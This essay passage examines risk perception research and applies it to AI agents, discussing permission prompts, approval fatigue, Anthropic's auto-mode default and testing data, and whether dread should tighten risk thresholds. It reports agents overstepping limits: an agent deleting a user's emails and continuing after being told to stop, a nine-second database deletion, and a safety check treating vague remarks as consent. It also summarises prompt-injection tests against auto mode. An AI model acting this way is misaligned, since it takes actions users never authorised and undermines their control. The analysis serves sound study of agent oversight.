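One possible reason for the failed replication is that participants in 2013 judged a risk already acceptable two thirds of the time, compared with 40 percent in 1978. Many of the activities had become safer in between. A few extreme answers may also have distorted the adjustment factors. The 33 people who had rated risks wanted skiing to be 12.1 times safer on average, but were content with smoking as it was. If two thirds of them had called skiing's risk acceptable, the other eleven would have had to ask,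 on average, for it to be more than 1,000 times safer (12.1³ is about 1,770). The same calculation for motor vehicles gives almost 500. Perhaps more people than usual objected to skiing, but it is at least as likely that some participants typed very large numbers. The failed replication is therefore a reason to doubt the questionnaire's measure of acceptable risk, and only weak evidence that benefits don't matter to people.

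Fox-Glassman and Weber also used regression, which estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. The nine features together accounted for 82 percent of the variation in perceived risk. As expected, perceived risk rose by 10.2 points for each one-point move towards "involuntary" and by 14.4 for each one-point move towards "new". Surprisingly, it also rose by 14.7 points for each point of additional control and by 17.3 for each point of better knowledge among those exposed. Dread and severity had no reliable effect of their own.

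Fox-Glassman and Weber explain the surprising results by noting that the riskiest activities, such as smoking, police work and firefighting, are usually ones people take on knowingly. This makes sense, but the results don't show that giving people control over a risk makes it seem worse. The regression had to estimate nine effects from only 30 activities, and the features overlap heavily. For example, newness and poor knowledge among those exposed had a correlation of 0.86, so few activities had one without the other, which made their effects hard to separate.

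A simpler regression on the two factors is more reliable. Perceived risk rose with dread risk and fell by about as much with unknown risk. The two factors explained only 21 percent of the variation in acceptable risk. People accepted somewhat less risk from activities they thought were poorly understood, but dread had no reliable effect, and adding benefit to the regression did not improve the prediction. The features therefore predict perceived risk much better than acceptable risk.

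### Is it still about the number of deaths?

Some of what looks like a reaction to dread may be a belief about how many people could die. In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein compared how laypeople and experts rated the same 30 activities. The experts' ratings closely followed annual deaths and had no relation to any of the nine features. Laypeople's ratings followed deaths only moderately. League members ranked nuclear power riskiest, while the experts ranked it twentieth.

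People see nuclear power as riskier than its usual death toll would suggest, and researchers concluded that its potential for disaster explained much or all of the difference. Laypeople can estimate annual deaths reasonably well when asked, so the difference doesn't come from misjudging an average year. When the researchers asked how much worse a disastrous year would be, almost 40 percent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power in such a year, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. A government-sponsored study of reactor safety had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths. Disaster potential explained little for most of the other activities, where people seldom imagine disasters.

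A rating of "dread" doesn't show whether a person expects more deaths or wants extra safety for some other reason. Someone who rejects nuclear power because she expects 100,000 deaths may weigh each death exactly as an expert does. She and the expert disagree about a fact, and evidence might bring them closer. Someone who expects 3,300 deaths and still demands extra safety has a different preference from the expert. Whether dread should make a threshold stricter depends partly on which of these reasons explains the rating.

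People also react to what they learn from an accident about future danger. Slovic and colleagues asked 21 women to judge ten imaginary accidents. Some, such as a partial meltdown that killed one person in a nuclear plant, revealed something new about the danger, while others, such as a bus skidding on ice and killing 27 people, did not. The grief the women expected depended mainly on the number of deaths, but how much they would worry, and how much effort they wanted to go into preventing a repeat, depended on how much the accident revealed.

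In a further study, 78 students rated how strongly an accident that killed one or two people would serve as a warning for each of 30 hazards. These ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the two factors combined. As such ratings would predict, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant led to stricter regulation and reduced operation of reactors around the world, even though it killed nobody at the time. The PocketOS deletion was a minor warning of the same kind. PocketOS got its data back, but the deletion exposed a weakness that Railway hurried to fix.

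### Objections and replies

The samples are small, and the original one was unrepresentative because the League's members were mostly liberal and environmentally minded. The replication and similar maps from students, business people and experts partly address this. But Fox-Glassman and Weber warn that neither their sample nor the original was large enough to compare the two sets of factors numerically. The broad pattern is therefore much more reliable than any coefficient.

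A more serious problem is that most of these studies average everyone's ratings for each activity and then compare activities. A pattern across activities need not hold for individuals. For example, people could agree that nuclear power is both dreaded and risky, even if those who dread it most don't rate it as riskier than others do. Slovic and colleagues accepted this and reanalysed the ratings from their 95 laypeople, checking separately for each hazard whether the people who rated it higher on a feature also thought it riskier.

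The links were much weaker. Averaged over the 30 hazards, the correlation with perceived risk fell from 0.68 to 0.19 for dread and from 0.71 to 0.26 for severity, and stayed near zero for voluntariness. Slovic and colleagues called this "modest support" and attributed part of the drop to careless answers and to hazards on which everyone agrees. They also cited a study by Gardner and colleagues, which deliberately recruited 367 people with differing views on nuclear power, from members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, to nuclear engineers. Many of the familiar relationships reappeared in that sample. Still, the evidence that these features explain why two people disagree about the same technology is far weaker than the evidence that they explain why bicycles and reactors seem different.

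The questionnaires also treated death as the harm that matters. Participants rated the risk of dying, and the severity scale ran from "certain not to be fatal" to "certain to be fatal". An agent that leaks a bank statement would score 1 on it, and so would one that picks the wrong seat. Slovic and colleagues agreed that death and illness are not enough to measure risk, and described an index by Fischhoff, Watson and Hope that adds up several kinds of harm:

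R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is the amount of one component and each w is its weight. For energy technologies, the components were deaths among workers, deaths among the public, illness, unknown risk and dread risk. For agents, they might include lost money, exposed secrets and hours of repair work. The ranking of the energy technologies depended on the weights. Slovic and colleagues wrote that choosing a definition of risk is a political act and that scientists should not do it alone.

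Other critics thought the whole approach overlooked politics. Douglas and Wildavsky argued in 1982 that it ignored the social processes that determine which dangers a society fears. Otway, who had earlier recalculated Starr's results, wrote with Thomas that disputes about risk are often really about whether institutions deserve their power and who gets the benefits. Slovic and colleagues replied that knowing how people think about risk can inform policy without settling every dispute, and can be used to challenge official assumptions as well as support them.

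That reply is fair but incomplete, because none of the nine scales measures trust in the company or regulator in charge. Tolerating a risk, in HSE's sense, includes having that trust, so a study that leaves it out may miss a large part of acceptance. A fixed list of features can also overstate how much people care about one of them. Slovic and colleagues mention that when Earle and Lindell asked open questions about industrial plants, nobody raised the welfare of future generations, although people had seemed to care about it when asked to rate it on a scale.

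### From power stations to AI

Recent studies of AI borrow from this work in different ways. *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale* (Molan, McCurry and colleagues, 2025) presents a 12-item questionnaire about how dangerous robots seem. Factor analysis produced four dimensions: emotional state, physical vulnerability, ominousness and cognitive readiness. Ominousness sounds something like dread, but none of the four obviously corresponds to unknown risk. The map of 30 technologies may not carry over to judgements about a single kind of machine. Physical vulnerability would also mean little for an agent that only handles email.

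*Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) describes a survey that is more directly about acceptance. Participants read about ten specific uses of AI and rated, from 1 to 5, how risky each one seemed and how willing they would be to adopt it. Asking both questions shows whether people would use a system despite thinking it risky. But the question about adoption only covers potential users' willingness to use a system themselves. It doesn't measure whether people would accept risks from someone else's agent, such as one that processes their private documents.

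Averages could also hide large differences between people. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) uses data from a national Pew Research Center survey to sort American adults into groups with similar views of AI's risks and benefits, and then compares the groups' concerns about road safety. If such groups differ sharply, a threshold based on the average view might suit very few people.

### One agent, rated twice

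The nine scales can at least show how differently two people may see the same agent. Suppose a traveller lets an agent read her email, book hotels and pay with her card. A friend travelling with her has emailed her a scan of his passport, so the agent can read that too. The ratings below are invented for illustration. They replace death with serious harm, and the last scale rates how likely the harm is to be permanent.

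| Feature | What 7 means | User | Friend | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | not chosen | 2 | 6 | She installed the agent; he only sent an email |
| Delay | harm comes later | 2 | 5 | A wrong charge shows up at once; identity fraud may take months |
| Knowledge among those exposed | not known | 4 | 6 | She has seen it make mistakes; he may not know it exists |
| Scientific knowledge | not known | 5 | 5 | Both depend on the same limited tests |
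| Controllability | controllable | 5 | 2 | She can require approval; he can only ask her to delete the scan |
| Newness | old and familiar | 2 | 2 | The technology is equally new for both |
| Catastrophic potential | harms many at once | 3 | 3 | Most errors affect one trip, but a shared fault could affect many |
| Dread | gut fear | 2 | 4 | A lost deposit is annoying; a stolen identity is frightening |
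| Severity | certain to be permanent | 3 | 5 | A bank may refund a charge; nobody can recall a copied passport |

The friend is worse off on six of the nine features and better off on none, but these studies don't establish that he will accept less risk than she does. If we put both columns into Fox-Glassman and Weber's regression, his perceived risk comes out about 13 points lower than hers, mainly because he has less control and knows less. This absurd prediction comes from using an equation fitted to differences between activities, such as smoking and vaccination, to compare two people's views of one agent.

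The evidence about individuals is more relevant, and in that evidence the features were only weakly linked to perceived risk. A developer who wants to know what the friend would accept will have to ask people in the friend's position. The user's ratings also need checking, because her 5 for control depends on the assumption that she reads each request before approving it.

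## Does a user who approves an agent's actions accept and control the risk?

The traveller's 5 out of 7 for control assumed that she reads each request before approving it. In such a request, called a permission prompt, the agent proposes an action, such as paying for a room, and waits for the user to answer yes or no. If she reads and understands every prompt, she controls what the agent does and knows what she is agreeing to, but clicking yes without looking is not evidence of either. Most of what researchers know about how people treat these prompts comes from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, and that evidence gives little support to the assumption that users read each one.

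### What it takes to accept a risk

For agents, it helps to be more specific about voluntariness than Starr was. A user voluntarily accepts an agent's risk if she knows roughly what could go wrong, has a real alternative, and can withdraw.

She doesn't need exact probabilities. A skier who knows that people break legs and occasionally die knows enough, even if she can't say how often. With an agent, it's enough to know which accounts and files it can reach, what kinds of mistake it makes, and which mistakes nobody can undo. Crane didn't know this about his token, and such gaps are probably common. The misconceptions listed in the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) include one about how to keep passwords and other credentials out of the agent's reach.

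An alternative is real if a reasonable person could live with it. Suppose a user's only choices are an agent that interrupts her a hundred times a day and one that never asks for approval. She may pick the second without being content with its risk, just as a shopper may buy an ordinary power mower because no shop stocks a safer one.

Withdrawing can be surprisingly hard. On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and not to act until she told it to. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts that the same routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much bigger, and the instruction to wait seems to have been lost when the agent condensed the mail to fit its working memory. The agent started deleting emails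 and carried on after Yue told it to stop. She understood the dangers better than almost any user and had plenty of alternatives, but she couldn't halt the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer. An agent may also finish before anyone can stop it, as the one at PocketOS did in nine seconds.

A person can accept a risk without controlling it, as an airline passenger does. The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, involves both acceptance and control. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Law Institute's definition, under which the principal (the person represented) agrees that someone else will act on her behalf and "subject to the principal's control". When an AI agent shows a permission prompt, the user's single click is meant to provide both acceptance and control.

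### Why people approve almost everything

Claude Code writes and runs software, usually with access to files on the user's own computer. In Manual mode, it asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode*. In bypassPermissions mode, it does nearly everything without asking. Anthropic recommends this mode only inside isolated containers and virtual machines, where an agent can do little damage.

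Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed, and 62 percent of users had at some time bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. Almost half of active users had written rules that approve some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly any command. But when Claude Code presented a plan for a piece of work, users rejected it 39 percent of the time.

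The figures for prompts don't necessarily show that programmers accept practically every risk their agent poses, because most commands an agent proposes are harmless, such as listing files or running tests. If 97 out of 100 are fine, a user who reads all of them carefully will approve only three fewer than a user who approves everything unread, so their approval rates hardly distinguish them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) mentions one practitioner's proposal to give an agent more freedom once people approve about 95 percent of its actions unchanged, and notes that no measurement supports the cutoff. Claude Code's users appear to have passed it already. The same work suggests comparing approvals with how often people later have to reverse the approved actions. If both are rising, users have probably stopped checking the actions they approve.

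The contrast with plans suggests that users pay attention when they have something worth reading. A plan arrives once, before the work starts, and describes the work in terms of what the user wants, while an approval prompt arrives in the middle of something else and may show a line of code. Still, a programmer can reject a plan because she prefers a different design, not because she sees a danger. The 39 percent shows that people are willing to say no to Claude Code, but not that they would notice a harmful step in a plan.

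Anthropic calls the loss of attention "approval fatigue", but an older Anthropic study suggests that habit is not the only cause. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20 percent of sessions. By their 750th session, the share is over 40 percent, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, which Anthropic described as a "steady accumulation of trust". Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often during complex tasks. People who were clicking only from habit would have no reason to do so. Some had apparently stopped checking single steps in order to watch the work as a whole. But users whose agent caused damage early on may have quit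 before reaching 750 sessions, which would partly explain the trust among those who remained.

The choice offered to users was also badly designed. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), a user tired of prompts could either set up a sandbox, which confines the agent but needs new configuration for every added capability, or bypass the prompts and have no protection. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, reports that Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, wanted neither. Zhou built a prototype that sent each action to a small AI model, approved the routine 90 percent automatically and passed anything sensitive to a human. Someone indifferent to the risk would not have built it. Chad Kunsman of Gusto, a software company, had likewise wanted the speed of bypassing prompts without the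 exposure to planted instructions.

A user who switches off every prompt thus only partly meets the conditions for acceptance. She knows that the agent will no longer ask, and she can turn the prompts back on whenever she likes, but she can't reverse what has happened in the meantime. If her only other option was a hundred interruptions a day, her choice is weak evidence of how much danger she finds acceptable, and it is weaker still if she doesn't know what the agent can reach. If she runs the agent in a container with nothing valuable in it, switching off the prompts may be a sign of care. Anthropic's figure of 25 percent includes all of these users.

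### One dangerous command

The approval figures would be more informative if we knew what users do when a prompt is dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it was harmless because only the text of the prompt had changed.

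Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a second AI model, instead of the user, reviews the agent's actions. The table shows the results for the same 1,053 commands. The 137 and the 110 are derived from Anthropic's figures.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
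| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and the automated check blocked 89 percent. Requiring approval from both the check and a tired tester would have blocked 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers were worse at catching commands the check had missed (6 of 116, or 5 percent) than those it had caught (137 of 937, or 15 percent).

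Early in a session, testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they blocked about 5 percent, while the automated check did equally well throughout. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, although some of it could arise because testers who click through quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner than those who read. Fatigue can't explain why testers let through about 83 percent of dangerous commands near the start. Perhaps they didn't understand the commands, or assumed that the agent was competent.

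Participants may also have assumed, correctly, that nothing could really go wrong in a test environment, since none of them risked losing their own work. A programmer whose company's only database is at stake would probably look harder, so 13.6 percent may be too low for her. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may behave better than usual. Anthropic, which sells the product and wanted to change its default, designed the comparison and published the result. None of these doubts seems large enough to close the gap between 13.6 and 89 percent, but they make its size outside the study uncertain.

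This comparison is also with the average user, who clicks through prompts. In March, Anthropic wrote that for someone who carefully reviews every action, the automated check was "arguably a regression", and in August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a post on his software blog, agreed that the check was better than constant approvals but pointed out that it let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands. Doing better than an inattentive person is a modest standard, and it remains an open question whether a risk threshold should use it.

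Anthropic also studied sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from users who had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and again for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Grade 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity.

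This evidence avoids the artificial setting, but has other weaknesses. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and sessions might be flagged at different rates in the two modes. If each mode had 10,000 sessions, with 100 flagged under manual approval and 300 under auto mode, about six of the flagged manual sessions (6.3 percent) and seven of the flagged auto sessions (2.4 percent) would be harmful, so auto mode would be slightly worse overall. Users also chose their mode. Kunsman switches back to manual approval when he works on live infrastructure, as Anthropic advises. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more of the dangerous work, and so more of the serious harm, however well users review each action.

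Attacks are a harder test than accidents. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, wrote synthetic attacks to defeat the check, and Anthropic's improvements in response cut the share the check missed from 12 to 7 percent. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried 720 times to hijack Anthropic's models in auto mode with instructions hidden in web pages and other material, and never succeeded. Willison still wanted more independent confirmation. He described a software package with instructions for the agent to download a second, malicious package before running some tests, and couldn't see how any version of auto mode would stop it. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested an earlier version on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a far higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported.

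In Anthropic's own results, that earlier version of the automated check missed 17 percent of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the check took this as permission to overwrite the code's history. Anthropic calls such remarks "approval-shaped evidence". A model that approves actions for a user still has to infer what she consented to, using only her earlier messages.

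### When the vendor changes the default

Anthropic acted on these results. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team subscriptions started in auto mode. Users who had never set a default saw an in-product notice, and those who had set one might be asked once whether to switch. Anyone who had pinned a default kept it. *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) reported that by late September auto mode was the starting mode on every plan for people who used the agent in a terminal or in VS Code, a code editor. Anthropic's documentation still described it that way in early December.

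The latest extension of auto mode reaches well beyond programmers. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before it became the default in their organisations. Anthropic said it had used its findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but the published data came only from Claude Code. A check that catches destructive shell commands may or may not catch an email that shouldn't be sent.

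Making auto mode the default changed hardly anything for users who already preferred it. Jeroen Vonk, a Dutch blogger, had moved all his work into it in June. "I knew what it did," he wrote of that decision, "and if it went wrong that was on me." *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (Vonk, 2026) distinguishes his choice from a default, which also covers everyone who never thought about it. Both kinds of user can return to manual approval by pressing two keys, so both have an alternative and can withdraw, at least from future actions. But they differ in what they know. If a user dismissed the notice unread, the fact that she left auto mode on isn't evidence that she accepts what the check might miss.

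Anthropic could fairly reply that users didn't choose the old default, manual approval, either, and that if the tester experiment is roughly right, most of them were running a larger risk under it without knowing. A vendor has to pick some starting mode, and it seems reasonable to pick the one most users would want if they had the facts. This is a good argument that the new default benefits the average user, but it doesn't show that any particular user agreed to it, and it is weaker for careful users. If a programmer used to catch 95 of every 100 dangerous commands and the automated check catches 89, the number that get through more than doubles, from 5 to 11. She can switch back to manual approval, but only once she learns that the default has changed.

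A vendor can also change what an agent does when its user doesn't answer a question. Alders (2026), in *Claude Code*, objected to an update of 1 July 2026 that put a timer of about 60 seconds on the agent's questions to its user. If no answer came in time, the agent could continue without one. According to Alders, the documentation was updated only after the change. A user who stepped away, believing that the agent would wait for her, would have been wrong about how much control she had. Unlike the move to auto mode, this change did not add a second reviewer.

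### When the employer chooses

In February 2026, Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, gave Claude Code to all 550 of its employees and encouraged them to spend about two hours a week automating the repetitive parts of their jobs. It later used administrator-controlled settings to make auto mode the default for everyone. Vorwerck's article quotes staff who like the arrangement, including a manager, Evan Magnussen, who said employees saw it as a weight off their shoulders. But this is a vendor's article about its customers, so it is unlikely to include people who disliked the arrangement.

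An employee in this position may know a good deal about the agent, particularly if the company trains its staff, but she has weaker alternatives. Turning down a tool that her employer expects her to use could harm her more than using it would, and an administrator can lock the permission settings. In Starr's terms, somebody else sets the conditions. She may use the agent every day because it is part of a job she accepts, so her use shows very little about whether she accepts the agent's risks.

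It is also unclear which risks are the employee's to accept. If the agent deletes the company's files, the company bears the loss, and it arguably accepted that risk by choosing the agent and its settings. The employee risks being blamed. As Kunsman put it, "you're still responsible for what happens". That is fair for someone who, like him, can decide when to check each action by hand. It would be much less fair for an employee whose employer had set the permissions and assigned her more work than she could review. Zhou and Magnussen could also make such choices. Zhou goes back to approving actions himself when the agent comments on other people's code, and Magnussen configured it not to approve sending emails or Slack messages on his behalf. If a company lets employees tighten their own settings, though not necessarily loosen them, they regain some of the control they lost in the rollout.

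### Lower risk with less control

If the tester experiment is a guide, replacing prompts with an automated check makes users much safer. People let through 86.4 percent of the dangerous commands, while the check let through 11 percent. A user would have to run nearly eight times as many actions for the same number of dangerous ones to get through. Anthropic says that users on Team and Enterprise plans who adopted auto mode submit about 25 percent more proposed code changes. If dangerous commands rise by the same proportion, the number that gets through still falls to about a sixth of its previous level, or to a little under half using the smaller gap between flagged sessions.

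The same change also takes away a sense of control that people value. A user who approves each action feels that she is in charge, and in the surveys of technological risk, people's sense of control was one of the features that distinguished skiing from nuclear power. Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent which exceeds its instructions damages trust and perceived control even if no harm follows. In their example, a user asks only for suggestions about her inbox and finds that the agent has already deleted some promotional emails. The agent made a decision that was hers to make, even though she didn't want the emails.

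A user's sense of control is weak evidence that the user controls the decision. In a randomised trial reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin), 50 specialists in causal analysis used an AI coding agent to analyse a data set and recommend whether to continue a policy. A coin toss determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour at each of four analytical decisions and in the final recommendation. The agent then made the best honest case for that option, and the specialists didn't know that its preference was arbitrary. They followed the agent on 86 percent of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance, yet more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments and only 15 percent mentioned the agent.

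Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake, and a specialist might rightly feel that a conclusion she was persuaded of is her own. But a coin flip had determined most of the analysis, and the people in charge of it mostly didn't notice. Something similar may happen with permission prompts. A user who has clicked "approve" three hundred times can truthfully say that she authorised everything the agent did, even though she would very likely have approved a dangerous command without noticing.

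Approval prompts that a user doesn't read are therefore a worse basis for consent than they look. She accepts the agent's risk partly because she believes she would catch a serious mistake. If that belief is false, she doesn't know roughly what could go wrong, and she has accepted the risk partly because of an error that the prompts encourage. Removing the prompts could even make her consent better informed, provided that the vendor tells her plainly what has replaced them and what the replacement misses. If the vendor removes them without giving an explanation that she reads, her actual risk may be lower, but she has no control over it and no reason to consider whether she accepts it.

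Some users will still want to decide for themselves, even if this leads to more mistakes, just as some people prefer to drive when a better driver offers. If only their own files and money are at stake, there is no obvious reason to refuse them.

### Fewer and better decisions

A user can't carefully consider hundreds of small decisions a day, but she may be able to consider five. Plans are the most natural candidates because she approves them before anything irreversible has happened, and the 39 percent rejection rate shows that people don't approve them automatically. A plan can be a basis for consent only if it includes what the user would care about: which files and accounts the agent will touch, whom it will contact, and what it can't undo. She can't tell from "Clean up old branches" that the agent may delete branches her colleagues are using.

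Even a good plan has limits. The specialists in the coin-toss trial were making the sort of high-level judgement that a plan calls for, and they mostly went along with the agent. A plan may also fail to constrain the agent. Aleinikov notes that in Claude Code's plan mode, the agent can't edit files until the user approves the plan, but by default the automated check determines which commands it can run before then.

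Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that consulting the user helps. They ran 24 combinations of models and supporting software on 286 tasks based on real cases of agents exceeding their instructions. The agents overstepped in 19.2 percent of runs overall. The rate was 14.0 percent when the agent consulted the user before finishing and 21.6 percent when it did not. Agents that ask may also be more cautious in other ways, which could explain some of the difference. The user was also a simulation that refused every proposal outside its instructions, which made it far more alert than the testers in Anthropic's experiment.

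Prompts can still work if they are rare and appear where mistakes would be serious. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing in which an agent can edit files in the user's project folders freely but has to ask before submitting a job, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. It also has to ask before changing files elsewhere, because editing some of them could change its own permissions. Only a full "autopilot" setting turns off these prompts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends extending an agent's freedom one type of action at a time, with a separate record for each. A good record of restarting services doesn't justify letting the agent delete branches, because a restart is easy to reverse.

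For purchases, a spending limit lets the user decide once how much to risk. Suppose the traveller gives her agent a card that stops working after 600 dollars. Even if the agent keeps booking rooms in the wrong Naples, it can't spend more than that, so she can decide whether she could afford the loss without knowing how often it makes mistakes. The card company has to enforce the limit, because an instruction to the agent may be lost, as Yue's was. The limit doesn't prevent harms that don't involve the card, such as the agent sending her friend's passport scan to a stranger.

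Undo lets people change their minds after an agent has acted. Anthropic's automated check doesn't review edits inside a project folder because programmers can inspect them in the project's recorded history. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions gave users a similar chance to catch mistakes once it covered the route the agent had used. An undo period helps only if somebody notices the mistake before the period ends, so a user who no longer sees prompts may need a daily summary of what her agent did. Undo is less useful for actions such as sending an email, which the recipient may read within a minute.

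None of these measures removes the need for a default, since most people will keep whatever setting they are given. A vendor can at least explain the default in a notice. For auto mode, it might tell users that a second AI model now approves actions for them, that in a test this model missed about one in nine clearly dangerous commands, and that they should still check anything they couldn't bear to lose. The vendor could show the notice again when the agent gains access to something new, such as a bank account. It could then survey a sample of users on what their agent can do without asking them. If most of them get it wrong, the notice hasn't worked, and their continued use of the agent is poor evidence that they accept its risks.

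## Should dread make the threshold stricter?

Suppose two agents do the same work and cause the same expected harm. One often loses small amounts of its users' money. The other almost never fails, but it could empty thousands of bank accounts in one night, and people dread it. A regulator who looked only at expected harm would hold both agents to the same threshold, but one who followed public feeling would be stricter with the second, since people want tighter regulation of the hazards they dread.

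Economists and psychologists have disagreed about this question for decades. In *Risk within Reason*, the economists Zeckhauser and Viscusi argue that dread distorts priorities and leads to more deaths. Slovic and others who defend public judgement think dread reflects important things that a death count leaves out, such as catastrophe, unfairness and helplessness.

### What fear can cost

Zeckhauser and Viscusi complained that American society worried too much about unlikely but striking dangers, such as traces of carcinogens, and too little about driving and diet. They compared safety regulations by their cost per expected life saved. Fire protection in aeroplane cabins cost 200,000 dollars per life, while a 1979 rule on diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone in cattle feed, cost 132 million. That 132 million could have saved 660 lives through cabin fire protection, if enough additional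 protection was available at the same cost per life.

Dread explains only part of that gap. The American aviation regulator valued a life at the earnings lost, which made its rules look cheap, and the law on food additives ignored cost. Some risks are also easier to reduce than others.

The months after 11 September 2001 are a clearer case. An analysis of three months of government data in *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* suggests that more people died on the roads because fear led them to drive instead of fly than died as passengers on the four hijacked planes. The estimate depends on how many people would have died on the roads anyway, which nobody can observe.

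Users of agents can make the same kind of trade. A programmer who is afraid to let an AI model approve commands may go back to approving them herself, and if she is like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, she will let through more of the dangerous ones than the model would. A threshold strict enough to keep an agent off the market can force this trade on everyone at once, because people will do the work some other way, with its own mistakes.

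Zeckhauser and Viscusi also objected to regulators who build caution into their estimates by assuming the worst. In their example, one option has a 10 percent chance of carrying a 1 in 100 risk and is otherwise harmless, while the other is known to carry a 2 in 1,000 risk. The first option's average risk is 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000, which is half the risk of the second, but a regulator who plans for the worst case will reject it. They called this "lying to ourselves about what we expect". They allowed a decision maker to give a bad outcome extra weight, as long as the decision maker estimates its probability honestly. Dread could therefore count even on their view, if there is a good reason to give dreaded outcomes more weight.

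### Which parts of dread are reasons?

Other economists have trusted the public more. *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?* (Linnerooth-Buyer, 1993) quotes Freeman and Portney's warning that economists may dismiss as irrational "responses that make very real sense". Whether a response makes sense probably depends on which feature of the risk people are responding to. A feature is a reason for more safety if it would still matter to someone who knew the facts. Otherwise it only helps predict how the public will react.

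Expected harm already includes severity. Losing the only copy of a company's records is worse than losing a draft, so it gets a larger number in the sum. A further premium for severity would count it twice.

Fear is itself a harm, since someone who lies awake worrying about what an agent might do with her savings is worse off even if the agent never makes a mistake. Zeckhauser and Viscusi accept that people benefit from being reassured when an agency refuses to take chances with their health. Fear therefore belongs in the calculation, but as one more harm to weigh. A vendor may be able to relieve that fear more cheaply by letting the user withhold her bank password than by making a rare failure even rarer. If a threshold became stricter whenever people were more afraid, companies would also have a motive to frighten the public about their rivals.

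Helplessness is a better reason than dread for extra safety. The friend whose passport scan sits in the traveller's mailbox can't watch her agent, restrict it or switch it off, so he depends entirely on other people's precautions. He also gets little of the benefit, which makes the risk unfair to him. Both points hold even if he feels no dread, so a regulator who looks for unfairness by measuring dread will miss much of it.

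Newness is harder to classify. We know less about new risks, but we can learn about them, and Zeckhauser and Viscusi show that this can favour the unfamiliar option. Suppose an established treatment cures half of patients, while an experimental one is equally likely to cure everybody or nobody. For a single patient, they are equally good. With two patients treated in turn, it is better to start with the experiment. If it works, the doctor cures both, and if it fails, the second patient gets the established treatment:

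expected cures = ½ × 2 + ½ × ½ = 1.25

Using the established treatment for both patients gives an expected 1 cure. A company can test a new agent in the same way, by letting it work on a few files that have backups and expanding its access if it does well. The argument holds only if the first failure is small and somebody notices it before the next trial. It doesn't support releasing an untested agent to a million people on the same day, because there would be no later trial in which to use what the company learned.

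### One accident with 100 deaths, or 100 accidents with one

That leaves catastrophic potential. Some analysts have proposed to count an accident that kills N people as N to the power of α, where α is greater than 1:

social cost of one accident = N^α

Every death counts equally when the exponent is 1, but deaths in the same accident count for more when it is higher. The table compares one accident that kills 100 people with 100 accidents that kill one person each.

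| Exponent α | One accident, 100 deaths | 100 accidents, one death each | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 251 | 100 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |

Even an exponent as low as 1.2 can lead a regulator to choose the option in which more people die. Suppose a regulator has the money to prevent either one accident with 100 deaths or 250 separate accidents with one death each. The weighted harm is 251 for the large accident and 250 for the small ones combined, so the regulator prevents the large accident, and 150 more people die than if it had prevented the small ones.

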